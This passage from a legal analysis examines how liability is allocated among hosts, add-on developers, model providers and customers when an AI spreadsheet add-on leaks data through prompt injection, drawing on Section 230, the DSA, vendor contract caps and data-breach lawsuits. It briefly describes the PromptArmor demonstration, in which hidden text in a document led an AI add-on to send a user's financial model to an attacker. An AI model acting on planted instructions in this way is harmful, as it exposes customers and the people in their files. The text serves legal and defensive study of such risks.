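Advertising is harder for a host to disclaim. When it launched AgentExchange in March 2025, Salesforce announced that "rigorous security reviews and customer feedback ensure trust in every solution". But its technical documentation disclaims any guarantee, even after a security review. Salesforce's *Use Managed Packages to Develop Your AgentExchange Solution* (2023) contains milder versions of both statements. It opens by declaring that nothing matters more than customers' trust, then makes customers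 responsible for evaluating each add-on's security. A customer might reasonably ask why it should repeat a review that Salesforce is better able to carry out.

### Section 230 and the fake wallet

In the United States, a host's best defence may be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which Congress wrote for online speech. It says that nobody may treat the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that treated Prodigy, an online service, as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that ignored its users' posts would have been safer. Hosts could have a similar incentive not to review add-ons if each review made them liable for whatever they missed.

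*Diep v. Apple* applied Section 230 to a malicious app. Hadona Diep downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's App Store, believing it was a version of Toast Wallet, a genuine program for holding cryptocurrency. It was a fake, and Diep lost her coins. She and other users sued Apple. In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 barred the claims that blamed Apple for approving the app and failing to remove it, because those are a publisher's decisions.

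The court held that Section 230 didn't protect Apple from the claim that it had misled the plaintiffs about the safety of its store and its review process, because Apple had written those statements itself. However, the plaintiffs had not set out this claim in enough detail. The decision is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts, but it is the closest appeal ruling to a claim about a marketplace's security review.

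In the invented case, a claim that the host should have rejected the add-on would probably fail for the same reason. A claim about the host's advertising could survive Section 230 but still fail on other grounds. American courts often dismiss a general boast about trust as ordinary sales talk, but a badge for passing an independent review is specific enough to be true or false. Advertising claims also usually require that someone relied on the statement. The customer may have relied on it when choosing the add-on, but the 40,000 affected people never saw it.

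The law protects the host less if the claim targets its permission design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two teenagers who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't apply, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product. Snap could have met its duty without monitoring or changing anything its users posted.

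The same reasoning could apply to a host that offers only one permission covering every spreadsheet in the account, or lets any formula contact any server without approval. The host could fix both problems without reading any add-on's code. A claim that the host should have noticed an unusual burst of requests and cut the add-on off is harder to classify. The claimant would describe cutting it off as part of operating the host's own servers safely, while the host would describe it as removing someone else's product. A court could accept either description, and the outcome may depend on whether the claimant asks for a limit on all add-ons or complains only about this one.

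None of this means that the host would lose. Without Section 230, the claimant would still have to show that the host owed the affected people a duty and broke it. (The class actions against Salesforce raise that question.)

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union also protects hosts, but the protection depends on what they know. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores information for its users isn't liable for illegal content or activity it doesn't know about. In a claim for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent also counts as knowledge. Once the host knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to keep the protection. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose the protection merely because it investigates in good faith, and under Article 8, it has no general duty to monitor. A European host therefore has less reason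 than Prodigy had to fear that reviewing content will make it liable.

The DSA's definition of "illegal content" includes products and services that break EU or national law. An add-on with a security flaw doesn't obviously fit that definition, but it could if it fails to meet the GDPR's security standard. In the PromptArmor case, the researchers have described sending their private reports to OpenAI, not Google. If Google had no other warning, it had a good argument that it didn't know of the flaw until PromptArmor went public, though that argument would get weaker every day afterward.

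Article 30 requires online marketplaces to collect each trader's name, address, identity document and payment details, and to make their best efforts to find out whether the information is reliable. This could help victims of a malicious add-on, such as the fake AITOPIA sidebar, find someone to sue, but Article 30 doesn't require marketplaces to test the software. It also applies only to platforms through which consumers can buy from traders, so it doesn't cover a store that sells only to businesses, such as the customer in the invented case.

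The hosting exemption would be a poor defence for bad permission design, because it covers information that the host stores for someone else, not the host's own permissions and consent screen. The DSA also leaves data protection law unaffected. *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, concerned an anonymous advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The CJEU held that the website's operator was a controller of the data in the advertisement and couldn't use the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties.

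That case concerned the exemption in the EU's older e-commerce directive, which the DSA has since replaced with a very similar one. The case also involved a controller, whereas the host in the invented case is a processor. But a processor has its own security duty under Article 32, and there is no obvious reason why the exemption should excuse a processor from that duty when it doesn't excuse a controller. The UK, where the DSA doesn't apply, kept the older exemption when it left the EU.

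### Facebook and the duty to police outside apps

The clearest example of a regulator making a platform supervise other companies' software comes from the United States. Facebook had let outside apps collect data about their users and, for years, about those users' friends. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz whose developer passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook estimated that this might have involved the data of up to 87 million people, more than 300 for each installation. Most of them had never used the quiz. The 40,000 people in the invented case had likewise never used the add-on, and they outnumber its users by 800 to one.

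In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook. The agency alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their control over their data and had broken a 2012 order that required a reasonable privacy programme. According to the FTC, Facebook had given developers access to large amounts of data without screening them first. The FTC said Facebook had relied on developers' agreement to its terms, then enforced those terms inconsistently, sometimes depending on how much money a developer brought in.

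The new order requires Facebook to make each developer certify every year that it follows the platform's rules and give a purpose for each type of data it uses. Facebook must cut off a developer's access to data the developer can't justify using. It must also monitor apps through manual reviews and automated scans, test or audit compliance at least once a year, and punish violations according to their seriousness, without regard to the developer's commercial value.

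A claimant could use the FTC's order against Facebook to argue that a host must do more than make developers click to accept a contract. But the order is a settlement that binds only Facebook, and the FTC's case rested partly on promises Facebook had already made to the FTC. Annual certification would also do little against prompt injection, because an honest developer that hadn't discovered a flaw in its add-on would still certify its compliance. Regular testing would be more useful, provided the testers gave the add-on documents containing malicious instructions.

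### Should the host have to pay?

One argument for making the host pay is that it alone sees how every add-on on its platform behaves and can compare one customer's traffic with another's. It can also cut off an add-on for everyone at once, as Salesforce did with Drift and Gainsight, and it decides how much a hijacked add-on can reach.

An economic argument associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi also favors placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a thorough security test of an add-on costs $20,000 and 500 customers use it. If every customer commissioned its own test, they would spend $10 million in total, and the customer in the invented case would pay more for the test than for a year of the add-on. If the host tests it once and passes on the cost, each customer pays $40. Salesforce makes customers responsible for evaluating security, which looks inefficient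 on these figures, though a single test can't establish whether the add-on is suitable for each customer's most sensitive files.

But the host neither wrote the add-on nor chose to install it. Reviewing an AI add-on before publication can't guarantee much, because the developer can switch models on its own servers without submitting new code to the host. A host that reviewed everything carefully could still face a $3 million loss over an add-on that earned it nothing. Google takes no share of add-on sales in its marketplace, and Anthropic doesn't charge for a listing in its directory. Both still benefit indirectly, because having many add-ons makes a platform more attractive to customers.

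Strict liability, which would make the host pay even when it wasn't at fault, could also harm competition. A host would respond by raising fees, demanding expensive insurance or admitting only large developers that could honour an indemnity. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce all sell their own AI assistants for platforms that also support outside add-ons. If they were liable for every leak from a rival's product, they could cite that liability to justify excluding rivals. Customers might then face fewer leaks from outside add-ons, but they would have less choice and depend more on the host's assistant. These assistants are vulnerable to injection too, as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot showed.

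This objection is convincing against strict liability but much weaker against liability for fault. A host can offer narrow permissions, write accurate consent screens and respond to warnings without excluding anyone. Narrow permissions would also help small developers, who could request access to a single file without having to explain why they need the whole account.

European and American law differ most on how a host's response to a warning affects its liability. Suppose the add-on in the invented case leaked 10,000 people's data before anyone knew of the flaw, and another 30,000 people's data two weeks after the host received a precise report and did nothing. At $50 each, compensation for the second group would be $1.5 million. In the EU, the host would probably have lost the DSA exemption by then, and the second group could also argue that the host breached its own security duty by failing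 to act. In the United States, courts since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) have generally held that a warning doesn't remove the protection of Section 230. A claim that the host should have taken the add-on down could therefore fail for all 40,000 people, and their lawyers would do better to challenge the permissions that let the add-on read so many files.

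## Contract terms: disclaimers, caps and indemnities

A customer that cannot win against the host over its marketplace can still bring a claim under its own contracts. Proving a broken promise is often simpler than proving a breach of a wider legal duty. But the suppliers wrote these contracts, and they use disclaimers to reject responsibility for certain events and liability caps to limit what the customer can recover. They also include indemnities, which make one party cover another's losses from outsiders' claims. In the invented case, such terms could leave the customer bearing more than 99% of a $3 million loss, even if everyone agreed that the developer was at fault.

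### Who has a contract with whom

| Parties | Contract |
|---|---|
| Customer and host | Subscription agreement for the platform |
| Customer and developer | Terms accepted when installing or buying the add-on |
| Developer and model provider | Commercial terms for using the model |
| Developer and host | Marketplace agreement |
| Customer and model provider | None |
| Host and model provider | Usually none |
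| Affected people and the companies | Often none, though some may be clients of the customer |

The most important gap is the lack of a contract between the customer and the model provider. The provider may have promised the developer good security, but the customer normally can't enforce that promise because it isn't a party to their agreement. For the same reason, the provider normally can't rely on its liability cap against the customer. If the law lets the customer sue the provider without a contract, the customer might recover more from the provider than from the developer, whose contract with the customer may cap its liability.

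Otherwise, the customer claims from the developer, and the developer claims from the provider on terms that favour the provider. Under the Services Agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025, a developer could usually recover no more than it had paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. The developer also had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the developer's own product, and the cap on liability did not apply to this indemnity. If the provider in the invented case used these terms and the 40,000 people won $2 million from it in court, the developer could owe the provider the whole sum.

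Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also leave indemnities uncapped. They require the developer to cover claims related to the "inputs" that it or its users submit, and a document with hidden instructions becomes an input once the add-on sends it to the model. The developer doesn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the law or the contract, an exception that OpenAI's clause lacked.

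The contract terms differ if an employee signs up for the add-on alone, as happened at Vercel, which Context.ai said was not its customer. The employee may have accepted consumer terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for every action the AI takes on their behalf and cap Anthropic's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone paying $30 a month could therefore recover at most $180 from Anthropic, and the same limit would apply to the employer if the terms bind it.

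### What the standard terms promise

Customers that buy directly from an AI company or a host get similar terms. The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms, Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), updated on 1 June, and OpenAI's terms for businesses. The OpenAI column combines the Services Agreement with OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Salesforce |
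|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies' add-ons | Customer uses them at its own risk | Anthropic is not responsible for them | Salesforce is not responsible for data disclosed through them |
| What the AI does | Customer is responsible for what agentic features do and share | Customer decides whether outputs are suitable and need human review | Salesforce's AI features process data only on documented instructions |
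| Security | OpenAI follows its published security measures | Anthropic takes reasonable care of confidential information | Salesforce maintains appropriate safeguards |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, with exceptions | Indirect losses, including lost data | Indirect losses |
| Cap | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service concerned |

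None of these agreements sets a higher cap for data breaches. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists the same exceptions to the cap in OpenAI's terms dated 1 January 2026.

Salesforce's disclaimer addresses add-ons most directly, covering any disclosure that results from an outside application's access to customer data. Salesforce does not vouch for these applications, even if it has called them "certified". Its safeguards against unauthorised disclosure also exclude disclosure by the customer or its users. An injected add-on works with a user's token, so Salesforce could argue that the user disclosed the data. The customer would answer that a user who did not know about the transfer did not disclose the data.

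The promise about Salesforce's own AI features is more useful. If one of them followed a stranger's hidden instructions, it would seem to have processed data without the customer's documented instructions. The customer could claim for breach of contract without first settling the GDPR's harder question about instructions, although the cap would still apply. Salesforce also gives formal warranties about security, but if it breaks one, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract and get a refund of fees prepaid for the remaining period.

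OpenAI's security promise may also be hard to enforce after a prompt injection. The measures OpenAI published in November 2024 include single sign-on and multi-factor authentication for its staff. An attacker who plants text in a spreadsheet doesn't need a staff login, so OpenAI could have those measures in place and the data could still leak. A claim for breach of confidentiality looks stronger. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, everything the customer submits is confidential, and Anthropic may share it only with its staff, agents and advisers who need it.

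Some vendors reject more responsibility than these three. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes terms in which Docker, a maker of software development tools, disclaims liability for an AI agent's actions, even foreseeable ones. The terms also require customers to defend Docker against outsiders' claims over those actions. By contrast, Splunk, which sells software for analysing computer logs, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes like these, but the Docker terms it quotes are severe in themselves.

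### Is a company's own add-on a third-party app?

To Google, ChatGPT for Google Sheets is another company's product. Google's Workspace terms of July 2023, since replaced, left such products to separate terms between the customer and the supplier (Google, 2023). The add-on is OpenAI's own product, so OpenAI can't easily use the disclaimer it wrote for apps that it neither develops nor verifies.

OpenAI's definition of an "app" may include the add-on, because it covers anything that lets ChatGPT exchange information with an outside application, and Google Sheets is one. If so, the customer is "solely responsible" for the actions it takes with the add-on. But the user in PromptArmor's demonstration asked for help with a financial model, and the theft that followed is hard to describe as an action the user took.

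The sidebar can also connect to other companies' apps. The Google Workspace Marketplace page lists services such as Gmail, Stripe and SharePoint as sources users can bring information in from. If hidden text arrived through an outside company's app and ChatGPT then leaked a workbook, OpenAI might blame the app, which the customer used at its own risk. The customer would blame ChatGPT for acting on the text.

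The clause on agentic features is probably a bigger obstacle for the customer. It makes the customer responsible for what these features do and for the content they share "on your behalf". OpenAI's help pages suggest that the company regards the add-on as one of these features, since they count work in spreadsheets towards a usage limit shared with "other agentic features". OpenAI would stress that the customer decided what access to give the add-on. The customer could reply that the add-on was not acting on its behalf when it sent a financial model to a thief. That seems the more natural reading, but the clause also requires customers to set limits and review the AI's actions, so OpenAI could still accuse the customer of poor supervision.

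Whether the add-on was in beta may matter more than any of this. ConductAtlas (2026) found that OpenAI's business agreement dated 1 January 2026 rejected all liability for beta services. In April 2026 the add-on's Google Workspace Marketplace page listed limitations that applied "during the beta period", but by 31 May it called them current limitations and no longer mentioned a beta. A business whose data leaked between PromptArmor's private report on 8 May and its publication on 27 May might have to establish whether the add-on was still in beta, because beta status could reduce its maximum claim from a year's fees to nothing. Anthropic accepts slightly more liability for beta services. Its *Service Specific Terms* set the limit at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

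### What a cap does to a $3 million loss

If the contract in the invented case caps liability at 12 months' fees, the customer can recover at most 50 × $30 × 12 = $18,000, or 0.6% of its loss, even if it has paid the whole $3 million and the developer clearly broke their contract.

The cap would reach even that figure only if the customer had used the add-on for a year. These caps usually count fees paid before the incident, so after three months the maximum would be $4,500. A lawyer could easily charge more than that to bring the claim.

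| Contract term | Most the customer can recover | Loss left with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for beta services | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| 12 months' fees, leak after three months | $4,500 | $2,995,500 |
| 12 months' fees, leak after a year | $18,000 | $2,982,000 |
| Negotiated cap of $1 million for data breaches | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Lawyers often call the higher limit in the last row a super-cap. It lets the customer recover about 56 times as much as the ordinary cap, but the customer still bears two-thirds of the loss. The developer may not be able to recover everything it owes the customer from the model provider. If it has 200 customers like this one and spends $3,000 a year on the model for each, it pays the provider $600,000 a year, which is the most it can recover under a cap set at 12 months' fees. It would have to pay the other $400,000 itself, and more if the provider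 had not broken any promise.

### Losses that do not count

A high cap is of little use if the contract excludes most of the losses. Standard terms usually exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses, roughly those that follow from a party's particular circumstances rather than from the breach itself. Courts often disagree about which losses count as indirect.

A contract that excludes consequential losses can defeat a claim over leaked data, as it did in *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016). Leading Market Technologies had uploaded almost half a million email addresses to Silverpop, an email marketing provider. Hackers broke into Silverpop's systems in 2010, and the customer claimed that its list had lost its value. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, held that this was a consequential loss, which the contract excluded. The court reasoned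 that the customer had bought a marketing service, not a service for keeping the list safe, so the list's value was not part of what Silverpop had agreed to provide.

The developer of a spreadsheet assistant could likewise argue that the customer paid for help with spreadsheets, and that a leak does not make the formulas any worse. But the customer is claiming the $600,000 it spent on its response, not the market value of its data, and that expense is a very ordinary result of leaking 40,000 people's records. A promise of confidentiality would be worth little if it did not cover that expense. *Silverpop* is also an unpublished decision under Georgia law, so other courts are free to disagree with it.

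The exclusion of lost "data" in Anthropic's terms is easier to argue against, because a leak gives someone else a copy of the customer's workbook while the customer still has the original.

If an arbitrator accepted the response costs but treated the $2 million in compensation and the $400,000 fine as consequential losses, the customer would recover only the $600,000 in response costs, which is less than the $1 million cap. A customer that negotiates a super-cap should therefore also have the contract list notification, investigation and compensation as recoverable losses. Listing fines may not work, because some legal systems do not let a wrongdoer pass on a penalty.

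OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 lifted the exclusion of indirect losses if OpenAI breached its security measures or its duty of confidentiality. It kept the cap, so a claim could include more kinds of loss but still could not exceed a year's fees.

### The case for caps

Vendors argue they could not offer their products at current prices without these limits. Anthropic tells consumers it would not offer its services without them, and its commercial terms describe them as "an essential basis of the bargain".

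The argument for a cap is strongest for a small developer. With 200 customers paying $18,000 a year, the developer in the invented case earns $3.6 million a year. If its contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, it would owe its customers at most that amount, even if all of them suffered a leak. Without a cap, 200 leaks of $3 million each would cost $600 million. Leaks could realistically affect many customers, because hidden text that works against one customer's add-on will often work against another's.

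The customer also controls much of the risk, because it decides which workbooks the add-on can open. A developer that charges everyone $30 a month usually doesn't know whether those workbooks contain a florist's delivery list or a clinic's cancer diagnoses. If the developer's liability were unlimited, the florist's fee would have to cover part of the clinic's risk.

Customers can reply that the right price depends on how often leaks happen. If one customer in 1,000 suffers a $3 million leak each year, the expected cost is $3,000 per customer, or $5 per user a month. Many clinics would pay $35 instead of $30 for full protection. If the rate is one in 100, protection would cost another $50 a month, and many customers would do without the add-on. Nobody has published reliable figures on how often such leaks happen, but the developer is better placed than the customer to estimate them. A cap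 also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent leaks, since a developer that risks only $18,000 per customer saves little by removing a dangerous feature.

Some vendors are willing to accept uncapped liability for other kinds of claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce all promise to defend business customers against claims that the vendor's service infringes intellectual property, and OpenAI and Anthropic exempt that promise from their liability caps. None of the three promises to defend customers against claims by people whose data has leaked. The vendors would say that infringement depends mainly on how they built the service, while the size of a leak depends on the customer's files. That explains why they might want to limit their liability for leaks, but not why the limit should be so low.

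The vendors therefore have a convincing case against unlimited liability, which a small developer couldn't pay anyway. Their case for a cap at one year's fees is much weaker, because the fee depends on the number of users rather than the number of people in the files, which determines the harm. A cap of $25 for each person whose data leaked would come to $1 million in the invented case and cost the florist's supplier very little.

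### When the law overrides a cap

Courts may have few chances to rule on the AI companies' liability caps, because OpenAI and Anthropic require business customers to arbitrate disputes, usually in private. An arbitrator still has to apply the law, which limits what these caps can do.

Many American states refuse to enforce a liability cap against gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. *Delta Air Lines v. CrowdStrike* is the most prominent current example. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions.

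Delta sued in Georgia, where gross negligence means failing to take even slight care. It alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge let Delta pursue its claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, along with part of a fraud claim. For that ruling the judge assumed Delta's allegations were true, and did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent or how much Delta could recover.

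An injection case would need similarly bad facts. A developer that tested its add-on against hostile documents and missed one has taken at least slight care. A developer that never tested its add-on and let it run strangers' scripts looks more like CrowdStrike as Delta's complaint describes it. A developer that left a report unread, like the one PromptArmor sent to OpenAI, probably falls between the two. Reading such a report and deciding to do nothing would be much harder to defend.

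Anthropic and Salesforce choose California law for their US customers. California does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for fraud or wilful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to caps on damages as well as complete exclusions. The court also confirmed that companies may limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A developer whose add-on is hijacked has not usually injured anyone on purpose, so the rule on fraud and wilful injury will rarely help a claimant avoid a cap or exclusion.

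British law gives the customer a better chance of defeating a cap. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that uses its own standard terms can rely on a cap only if it proves that the cap was reasonable when the parties made the contract. The court considers the parties' bargaining power and, if the cap is a fixed sum, the supplier's resources and access to insurance. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a £100,000 cap after a software error led a council to claim about £1.3 million. ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the same court upheld a cap of about £104,600, the price of the software, against a claim of £5.5 million, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the deal.

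The customer in the invented case is in a position closer to the council's if it could not negotiate the developer's terms. The developer would argue that, unlike ICL, it is small and could not survive a $3 million claim. The Act may not apply if the contract chooses foreign law, and Anthropic's terms choose Irish law for British customers. The Act still applies if the main purpose of that choice is to evade it, but Anthropic has an ordinary reason for choosing Irish law because it contracts with these customers through an Irish company.

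In the EU, Article 13 of the Data Act protects businesses from unfair data-related terms imposed by another business. It covers contracts made after 12 September 2025. A term that limits liability for gross negligence or intentional acts is always unfair, and one that inappropriately limits liability for breach of contract is presumed unfair. Anthropic's and Salesforce's caps make no explicit exception for gross negligence, so they look vulnerable on that point. But Anthropic's clause applies only as far as the law permits, which may save the rest of it.

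The customer faces two difficulties. Article 13 covers terms on access to data, its use, and liability for breaking "data related obligations". A promise to keep workbooks confidential seems to qualify, but a vendor could argue that the article doesn't cover a general liability cap in a software contract. The article also protects a business only if it tried to negotiate the term and could not influence it. A customer that just clicked "I agree" may have given up its protection, so it is worth emailing the developer to ask for a higher cap, even if the developer is certain to refuse.

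### People who never signed

The customer's contract doesn't bind the 40,000 affected people, so the developer can't use the contract's liability cap to reduce a valid $2 million claim from them to $18,000. They may therefore pose a far greater financial risk to the developer than its customer does.

Some of these people may be able to enforce part of a contract. Salesforce's agreement rules out third-party rights, but for personal data from Europe it also provides for the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, which companies use when they send such data abroad. Those clauses let the people whose data is sent enforce many of the protections. The clauses also take priority over conflicting terms in the companies' other agreements.

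But an indemnity can shift the cost back to the customer. Under OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, business customers had to cover third parties' claims related to the content the customers submitted. If a business used OpenAI's own add-on and the affected people won $2 million from OpenAI, OpenAI could try to recover all of it from that business, because the liability cap did not apply to indemnities. The business could recover no more than a year's fees from OpenAI, unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Salesforce's customers give a similar indemnity, but Salesforce's cap makes no exception for them, so a customer would owe no more than it had paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

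## Negligence claims by people with no contract

The 40,000 people in the invented case have no contract to sue on, but they also never agreed to a cap on anyone's liability. No general US federal law gives them a right to compensation like the GDPR's. Their main claim is usually negligence, the area of law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Negligence law varies by state, so the same leak can support a good claim in Pennsylvania and a poor one in Georgia.

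A claimant has to prove that the company owed them a *duty* to take reasonable care, that it *breached* the duty, that the breach *caused* harm, and that the harm is a kind of *damage* the law compensates. In data breach cases, companies usually also argue that a criminal caused the harm and that the claimants lost only money.

Four recent groups of lawsuits concern suppliers whose customers lost other people's data:

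| Lawsuits | What the supplier provided | How the thieves got in |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion | File-transfer software | Flaws in the software |
| MOVEit | File-transfer software made by Progress Software | A flaw in the software |
| Snowflake | Online data storage | Passwords stolen from customers |
| Salesforce | Online customer records | Tricks played on customers' employees |

Most of the important rulings in these cases decide a motion to dismiss, which is a defendant's request to end the case at the start. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the claimants could win if they proved them. If a claim survives, the claimants can demand the company's internal documents, but they still have to persuade the judge that they can sue as a group and prove what they alleged. Most companies settle before that.

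### A concrete injury

Anyone who sues in a federal court must have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and those people could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false label had stayed in TransUnion's files and the risk that somebody might later see it was not a concrete injury.

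Federal appeals courts disagree about how much it matters that nobody has yet misused a person's leaked data. In *Tsao v. Captiva MVP* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit ruled that a restaurant customer could not sue after a hack because nobody had misused his data. He had cancelled his payment cards, but the court held that he could not create an injury by guarding against a risk that might never materialise. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), the First Circuit let two patients sue after thieves took their data from a pharmacy. Someone had filed a false tax return in one patient's name. Nobody had yet misused the other patient's data, but the court allowed that claim too, partly because the false tax return showed what the thieves wanted the data for.

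The factors the Second Circuit set out in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021) suit an injection case quite well. The court asks whether someone took the data deliberately, whether anyone has misused any of it, and how sensitive it is. In *McMorris*, an employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of about 130 workers' details to the whole company, and the workers lost because nobody had stolen anything. An attacker who plants instructions in a document to extract files acts deliberately, so the 40,000 people would satisfy the first factor. Their position would be much stronger if the workbooks contained social security numbers rather than names and past purchases, and stronger still if some of the records had turned up for sale.

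They might also avoid the problem by suing in state court, since state courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing. A defendant can usually move a large class action to federal court only if more than $5 million is at stake. The $2 million of compensation in the invented case is below that limit, although the claim could exceed it if the lawyers ask for more.

### Does a supplier owe a duty to strangers?

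American courts have traditionally been reluctant to make one person protect another from criminals. They make exceptions when the defendant created the danger or had a special relationship with the victim, and data breach claimants try to show that one of these exceptions applies.

The plaintiffs succeeded in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, required its employees to provide personal and financial information. Thieves stole the data of about 62,000 of them and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that UPMC had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it on internet-connected computers without adequate protection, and therefore owed its employees a duty of reasonable care.

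Georgia's Supreme Court reached the opposite result a year later in *McConnell v. Department of Labor*. A state employee had mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet with the names and social security numbers of 4,757 people to about 1,000 recipients. The court held that Georgia law contained no general duty to safeguard personal information. Some such claims can still proceed in the state. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit let a worker sue a former employer under Georgia law, because an employer has a closer relationship with the people whose data it collects.

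UPMC and the Georgia agency had both obtained the data directly. A software supplier may never have heard of the people in its customers' files. The Accellion litigation is the best precedent for claims against such a company. Accellion sold the File Transfer Appliance, an application that organisations used to send large or sensitive files. People whose information had leaked sued in February 2021, blaming the application's security weaknesses. Accellion asked the court to dismiss all eleven claims. According to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024), the federal court in Northern California held in October 2024 that the claimants had plausibly alleged a duty of care, even though they were consumers and Accellion's customers were organisations.

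An add-on developer would have trouble distinguishing itself from Accellion on this point. A company that sells a tool for transferring sensitive files knows that other people's data will pass through it, and so does a company that sells an assistant for business spreadsheets. The developer could argue that many spreadsheets contain no personal data, but that argument would be harder to make if it sold the assistant to a clinic, whose spreadsheets are likely to contain patient data.

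The chain of suppliers was often longer in the MOVEit cases. In May 2023 a criminal group began exploiting a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, and it eventually took data from more than 2,600 organisations. One of them was PBI Research Services, which pension funds and insurers use to check whether their members have died. A retired person might have chosen the insurer, but not PBI, which the insurer had hired, or Progress, whose software PBI used.

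A federal panel sent the MOVEit lawsuits to Judge Allison Burroughs in Massachusetts, who largely rejected the defendants' argument about standing in December 2024. In Orders 22 (31 July 2025) and 23, she ruled on motions to dismiss from Progress, which makes the software, and several companies that had used it. She dismissed some claims but allowed negligence claims to proceed against Progress and companies further along the chain. A company therefore can't count on getting a negligence claim dismissed at this stage just because another company wrote the faulty code or held the data.

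The comparison with prompt injection is weaker for the flaw itself. MOVEit was vulnerable to SQL injection, which has a standard fix, so the claimants could argue that Progress had failed to apply it. Prompt injection has no standard fix, so a claimant would need to object to what the developer let the model do after an injection succeeded.

### Weighing a precaution against the harm

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand suggested that a failure to take a precaution is negligent if

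B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. A more general version compares the burden with the expected loss that the precaution would prevent, since few precautions work every time.

Suppose the developer in the invented case could stop its add-on from contacting unknown servers at a cost of $100,000 a year, including sales lost because the add-on is less useful. It has 200 customers, and one customer in 1,000 suffers a leak each year, so it can expect 0.2 leaks a year. If each leak does $2 million of harm to the people affected, the expected harm is $400,000 a year. A restriction that prevented every leak would prevent more harm than it cost, so leaving it out would be negligent. If it prevented only one leak in five, it would prevent $80,000 of harm a year, which is less than its cost, and the developer could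 reasonably leave it out.

Courts rarely have figures this neat, and juries don't usually do the calculation. But the formula explains why a claimant's lawyers would want the developer's internal tests. A test showing that blocking unknown servers stopped nearly every attack would help their case more than general evidence that prompt injection is dangerous.

The Snowflake litigation concerns an easy precaution that customers could have taken themselves. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to log in to companies' accounts at Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company. The security firm Mandiant traced the break-ins it investigated to login details taken from customers, often by malware, and found that the affected accounts lacked multi-factor authentication. Snowflake could argue that its own systems had worked properly and that its customers had left the protection off. The claimants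 could reply that a company holding so much sensitive data should have required it. Snowflake did not give administrators a simple way to require it for all their users until July 2024, after the thefts.

MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025) reports that at the end of October 2025 a federal judge in Montana refused to dismiss consumers' lawsuits against Snowflake and several of its well-known clients. The surviving claims included some under Montana and Massachusetts consumer protection laws and California's privacy law. A day later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025), the judge allowed negligence claims to proceed from parents and students in Los Angeles, whose school district was among at least 165 organisations affected.

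So a supplier may have to defend itself even when its customers failed to use a safeguard, and the customers may have to defend themselves too. A jury could still decide that Snowflake acted reasonably by offering the safeguard and letting companies with their own security staff decide whether to use it.

A developer whose add-on has an optional approval setting would probably make Snowflake's argument. Snowflake's customers had neglected a safeguard that would probably have worked, and the developer's argument would have some force if the customer had switched the approval setting off. It would have no force on the facts of the PromptArmor demonstration, because the user had turned automatic edits off and the script ran anyway.

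### The criminal's part

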